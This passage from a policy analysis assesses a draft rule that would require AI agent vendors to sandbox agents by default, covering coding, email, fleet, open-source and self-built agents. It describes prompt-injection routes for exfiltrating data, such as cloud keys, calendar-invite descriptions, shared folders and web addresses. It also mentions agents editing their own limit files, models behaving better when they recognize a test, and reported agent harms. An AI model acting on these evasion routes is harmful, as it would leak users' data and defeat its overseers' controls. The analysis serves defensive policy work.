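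A regulator could reduce both problems by testing several free sandboxes and presuming that a vendor complies if it uses one unmodified. Anthropic and Microsoft already give away suitable components. A small vendor would still have to answer customers' complaints about blocked commands, which may cost more than installing the sandbox.

Clause 1 also leaves out AI companies' own use of agents, which caused nearly all of the serious third-party harm recorded so far. This is the rule's biggest gap. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned a year before the break-ins that governance of AI companies' internal systems appeared to be absent. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

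Clause 1 wouldn't work well for laboratories, because a laboratory that tests hacking has to remove some of the limits a customer's agent should have. It needs isolation around the whole test, monitoring and a duty to report failures. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments. There is also an economic case for a common minimum because, as Crovitz and colleagues point out, a laboratory that pays for strong controls on its internal agents has less money to compete with rivals that don't.

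Lawmakers could pass both rules, but passing one could make them less likely to pass the other. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. If Congress responded to that breach with a rule about customers' default settings, it would not address the cause.

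### Should the rule name a technique?

Anthropic objects to mandates mainly because they become outdated. It expects new kinds of agents that nobody has anticipated, and argues that any specific technical requirement is likely to be either too narrow to be widely useful or too broad to be effective. A law requiring approval prompts, for example, would already be out of date.

The risk depends on the wording, and there are at least three options:

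- Name a technique, such as "run every command in a virtual machine". This is easy to check but ages worst. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favor virtual machines over containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. That is a real weakness, but a law naming virtual machines would also favor vendors that already use them.
- Name a result, such as "prevent 90% of harmful actions". This leaves vendors the most freedom, but nobody has a reliable count of harmful actions in ordinary use. A test could substitute for the count, but Mallah warns that models may recognize a test and behave better during it.
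- Name something the agent must be unable to do, such as "contact an unlisted address". The vendor can choose how to achieve this, and a regulator can check it directly.

Clause 3 takes the last approach. A tester can replace the model with a short script that requests forbidden actions, so the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The requirement will probably also age fairly slowly, since firewalls have blocked connections to chosen addresses for decades. Some parts will still go out of date. For example, "folders the customer has chosen" means little for an agent that works only in online accounts. The law should therefore let the regulator revise the list of limits, and it should expire unless lawmakers renew it.

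A classifier alone would not satisfy clause 3, because it can miss harmful actions. Mallah argues that one AI supervising another can't be the main defense, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive its supervisor. But the earlier cost estimates suggested that adding a sandbox to a good classifier may not be worthwhile for some users. A reasonable compromise would let a well-tested classifier replace most of the file limits, which mainly protect the user, but not the network limit. The agent would still have to be blocked from editing the files that control its limits, or it could remove the network limit.

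### Who may loosen the limits, and what happens when they fail

Any opt-out rule faces the objection that users will turn the protection off. People already bypass permission checks in many Claude Code sessions, so this would certainly happen. Clause 4 is meant to keep the easiest exception small. A programmer whose agent can't reach a documentation site can allow that site with a click, but can't permanently open access to the whole internet. Someone who needs open access can have it for a day, then has to ask again.

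As written, though, clause 4 could make agents less safe. Codex can use a second agent to review requests to leave the sandbox, and the clause would forbid this because it allows only a person to grant exceptions. Users would then see more prompts, and people review prompts badly. The clause should let software approve exceptions within bounds that the customer or administrator has set. For example, a reviewing model might allow a new source of software packages but never an upload of credentials.

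The one-day limit is also a guess. Mallah wants permissions to expire by default, which protects people who forget what they allowed months ago. But if an exception for a daily task expires every day, the user will soon renew it without thinking. Narrow exceptions should probably last until the project ends, and only broad ones should expire quickly.

Clause 5 requires the product to fail partly closed. If the sandbox can't start, the agent can still read the project and suggest edits for the programmer to make by hand. This avoids some of the trouble Anthropic had with Cowork. A programmer with an urgent deadline can grant a one-day exception and run commands without the sandbox. The clause mainly prevents the agent from running unprotected unless someone has decided to allow it.

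### How would anyone know whether a vendor complied?

A vendor could comply on paper by putting every website on its allowlist, marking "full access" as recommended during setup, or sandboxing only one of the agent's tools. The regulator should therefore buy the product, click through the setup as a hurried customer would, and try the forbidden actions with every tool that comes with the agent.

Mallah argues that self-assessment is not enough and that people with no commercial interest in the product should identify its risks. Audits that vendors pay for would only partly solve this, since vendors can choose lenient auditors. A regulator could instead buy products and test them itself, which costs small vendors less but depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff.

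Vendors should also report how many customers turn off each limit. If 80% remove the network limit in the first week, the default is either too strict or too easy to remove, and a published list of settings wouldn't reveal that. Anthropic has asked for more companies to publish research on how people use agents and respond to safeguards, and it suggests adding measurement requirements to regulation where appropriate, so this requirement might meet less resistance than the others.

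### A coding agent on a laptop

The draft rule works best for a coding agent. If a programmer asks the agent to fix failing tests, it can edit the project, run the tests and download packages from the usual sources. If a malicious file contains instructions to send the programmer's cloud keys to an attacker, the agent can't read the keys or reach the attacker's address.

GitHub and Anthropic would have to turn their sandboxes on by default. All four vendors, including OpenAI and Cursor, run part of the agent outside the sandbox. Clause 2 applies to the whole agent, so they would have to set separate limits on those parts, such as a web-fetching tool or a connected program. OpenAI would also have to change the Codex setting that opens the whole network at once.

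Most of the burden would fall on programmers who constantly install unfamiliar software. For Windows users without administrator rights, the agent might only be able to read files and make suggestions, unless the vendor finds a strong way to contain it that doesn't need those rights. Microsoft could help by building one into Windows.

### An email and shopping agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to answer routine emails and reorder printer ink. The agent has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence, write to other people and spend money. These abilities make prompt injection dangerous, and the user granted all of them on purpose. A file sandbox restricts none of them, and a network limit has to allow the email service and the shops.

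Suppose the vendor caps the agent at ten messages an hour and $50 a day. This would stop a hijacked agent from emailing everyone in the address book. It would also stop an agent from renewing a $1 million contract without a human check, an extreme case that the contract software company Docusign raised with NIST. But it would not stop an agent from forwarding a confidential contract to an attacker in a single email.

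Agents can also find routes that the vendor didn't think to limit. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that could pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Under clause 2, a vendor that capped emails but not invitations would leave a gap, and connecting another service might create a new one.

Stricter limits might come from the services the agent uses. Anthropic notes that an agent that has to read some email doesn't need access to all of it, and one that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay every possible recipient. But it says technical support for these narrow permissions is uneven. A vendor can filter messages in its own software, but a limit enforced by the service would hold even if the agent's software failed. An example would be a bank permission that lets the agent pay only three named shops.

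The rule could do more harm than good if customers took "meets the containment standard" to mean that an email agent is safe. They might connect accounts they would otherwise have kept separate. The vendor's published statement should therefore begin with what the agent can still do, for example "can send up to ten emails an hour to anyone, without asking you".

### A company's fleet of agents

Suppose an insurance company has administrators who configure its 300 agents. The vendor's defaults matter less here because the administrators will replace most of them. The rule is still useful because an administrator who overlooks a setting gets the strict version, and employees can't loosen settings themselves.

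But a fleet can leak data even if every agent in it complies. Suppose one agent can read customers' medical records but has no network access, while another researches repair prices online but can't read the records. If both have access to a shared folder, a prompt injection could lead the first to save records there and the second to send them out. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

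Mallah makes this objection more generally, warning that a framework that certifies agents one by one "produces a false sense of security". The insurance example suggests a partial fix. Clause 2 should count shared folders and messages between agents as network destinations, so agents can't exchange data until an administrator allows it. The administrator would then have to consider what each pair of agents can do together. With 300 agents there are 44,850 possible pairs, so in practice the company would have to sort the agents into groups and restrict what passes between groups.

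The rule also does little to protect outsiders if the company decides its work needs broad access, though liability should work better for companies than for individuals.

### A free open-source agent

In agents like OpenClaw, a program called the runtime does the job of the harness described earlier, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A limit could go into the runtime, but anyone can remove it when the code is open source.

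Clause 1 exempts volunteers who publish such an agent for free. A legal duty could drive some of them to stop, since they earn nothing from the project and can't afford a lawyer. It would also achieve little, because users could download a modified copy from someone else. The exemption doesn't cover a company that gives away an agent to sell access to its model, or one that charges for a ready-made OpenClaw service.

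This protects open-source development fairly well but leaves a serious gap. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, and one of its agents attacked Scott Shambaugh. It is also popular with people who may know little about security. Governments could offer help instead of penalties. Crovitz and colleagues suggest that NIST's AI center could publish open-source security tools for organizations that can't build their own. If a sandbox were free, well tested and easy to add, OpenClaw's developers might well turn it on by default, though users would still have to keep it on.

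### An agent the customer assembles

A small law firm might pay for access to a model, download a free framework (code for building agents) and write a few tools that search its case files. The model service supplies text and has no control over the tools. The framework's developers don't know which tools the firm will connect to it. The firm makes the important choices but doesn't sell an agent to anyone, so nobody counts as the vendor under clause 1.

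In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a paper funded by Microsoft, Tang and Saadé (2026) argue that governance shouldn't put all the responsibility on one party in such cases. They propose documentation called "agent cards", in which the model provider would describe the model's abilities and safety limits, the platform would describe what the agent can connect to, and the deployer would record the permissions it granted. The cards would help an investigator after an accident, but they wouldn't limit what the agent could do beforehand.

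If the model service were responsible, it would at least be clear who must comply. But the service can't see whether the law firm runs its tools in a sandbox, so it would have to demand proof from every customer or refuse to support risky tools. Tang and Saadé expect that platforms with full responsibility might severely restrict what agents can do.

A duty on components would be more practical. If a company supplies a framework commercially and includes a tool for running commands, that tool should run in a sandbox by default. The duty would not cover a framework that only passes messages between a model and the customer's own code. If the law firm later sold its agent to other firms, it would become the vendor. Until then, the rule would not cover the tools it wrote itself, and a stranger harmed by them would have to rely on ordinary liability.

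### Narrower instruments

Governments have options that cost less than the full rule, but most of them address only one or two of the three market failures:

| Instrument | Harm to strangers | Buyers who can't judge security | Users who misjudge their own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-clause rule | Helps where exceptions are narrow | Helps if a regulator tests products | Helps most |
| Published statement of defaults | Almost no help | Helps most | Helps those who read it |
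| Government purchasing rules | Help if the buyer counts strangers' losses | Help government, and others who copy its choices | Little help |
| Duty to contain or explain | Helps only if the explanation must cover strangers | Helps | Helps if vendors choose to contain |
| Rule on network access and irreversible actions | Helps most | Helps a little | Helps with some risks |
| Safe harbour | Little help while victims rarely sue | Helps if an independent body checks | Helps if vendors take it up |

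The cheapest requirement would be a published statement of defaults. Vendors would tell buyers, in a standard format, whether the sandbox is on by default, what it doesn't cover and whether the agent keeps running without it if it fails. Few buyers could find this out for themselves today. Reviewers, insurers and courts would probably use the statement more than customers. It wouldn't correct the externality, because even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for strangers' safety.

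Government purchasing rules can partly correct for buyers who ignore losses to strangers, because a public agency can decide to count those losses. Crovitz and colleagues want the US military to make security standards a condition of its AI contracts, and a 2026 defense law already calls for a framework of such standards. Their proposed conditions aim mainly to stop enemies from corrupting a model during training, but a contract could require containment in the same way. Agencies might write strict conditions and then waive them, much as they once declined to buy secure computers that were slower than ordinary ones. Vendors might also build a strict edition for the government and leave the ordinary product unchanged.

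Under a duty to contain or explain, a vendor could leave containment off if it published its reasons. This suits a field in which vendors have most of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, could defend auto mode, but it would have to publish the missing comparison of its classifier with and without the sandbox. The law should also make vendors count strangers' losses. Otherwise, the vendor in the earlier worked example could justify leaving containment off by truthfully saying that it costs customers 10 and saves them only 6. Counting the 9 it saves strangers brings the savings to 15, so the vendor should turn it on. Someone would still have to challenge bad explanations, or vendors would soon copy each other's wording.

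A safe harbour would protect vendors from some liability if they shipped containment on by default, but vendors currently have little liability to escape. If they pay for only one-eighth of strangers' losses, as in the earlier example, that liability costs about 1.1 per user each year. Containment costs each user a net 4, so a vendor would lose more in sales than it gained in protection. A safe harbour would appeal more to vendors if lawmakers first made them pay for more of the harm.

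A rule that covered only outside network access and irreversible actions would most closely target the harm agents can do to people other than their users. It would leave ordinary file limits to the market, since users already have good reason to want them. It would also be less open to criticism as paternalistic, because users could take whatever risks they liked with their own files. For a coding agent, this narrower rule would give outsiders most of the benefit of the full rule.

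A requirement that covers only network access isn't necessarily much less burdensome than a broader one, because agents run into the network limit most often. It is hardest to write for agents that browse the web. A vendor might let the agent open any page but block it from submitting forms or uploading files until the user approves the site. That would prevent many attacks and unwanted purchases, but not every leak, because an agent can put stolen data in the web address it requests, and the attacker's server will record it.
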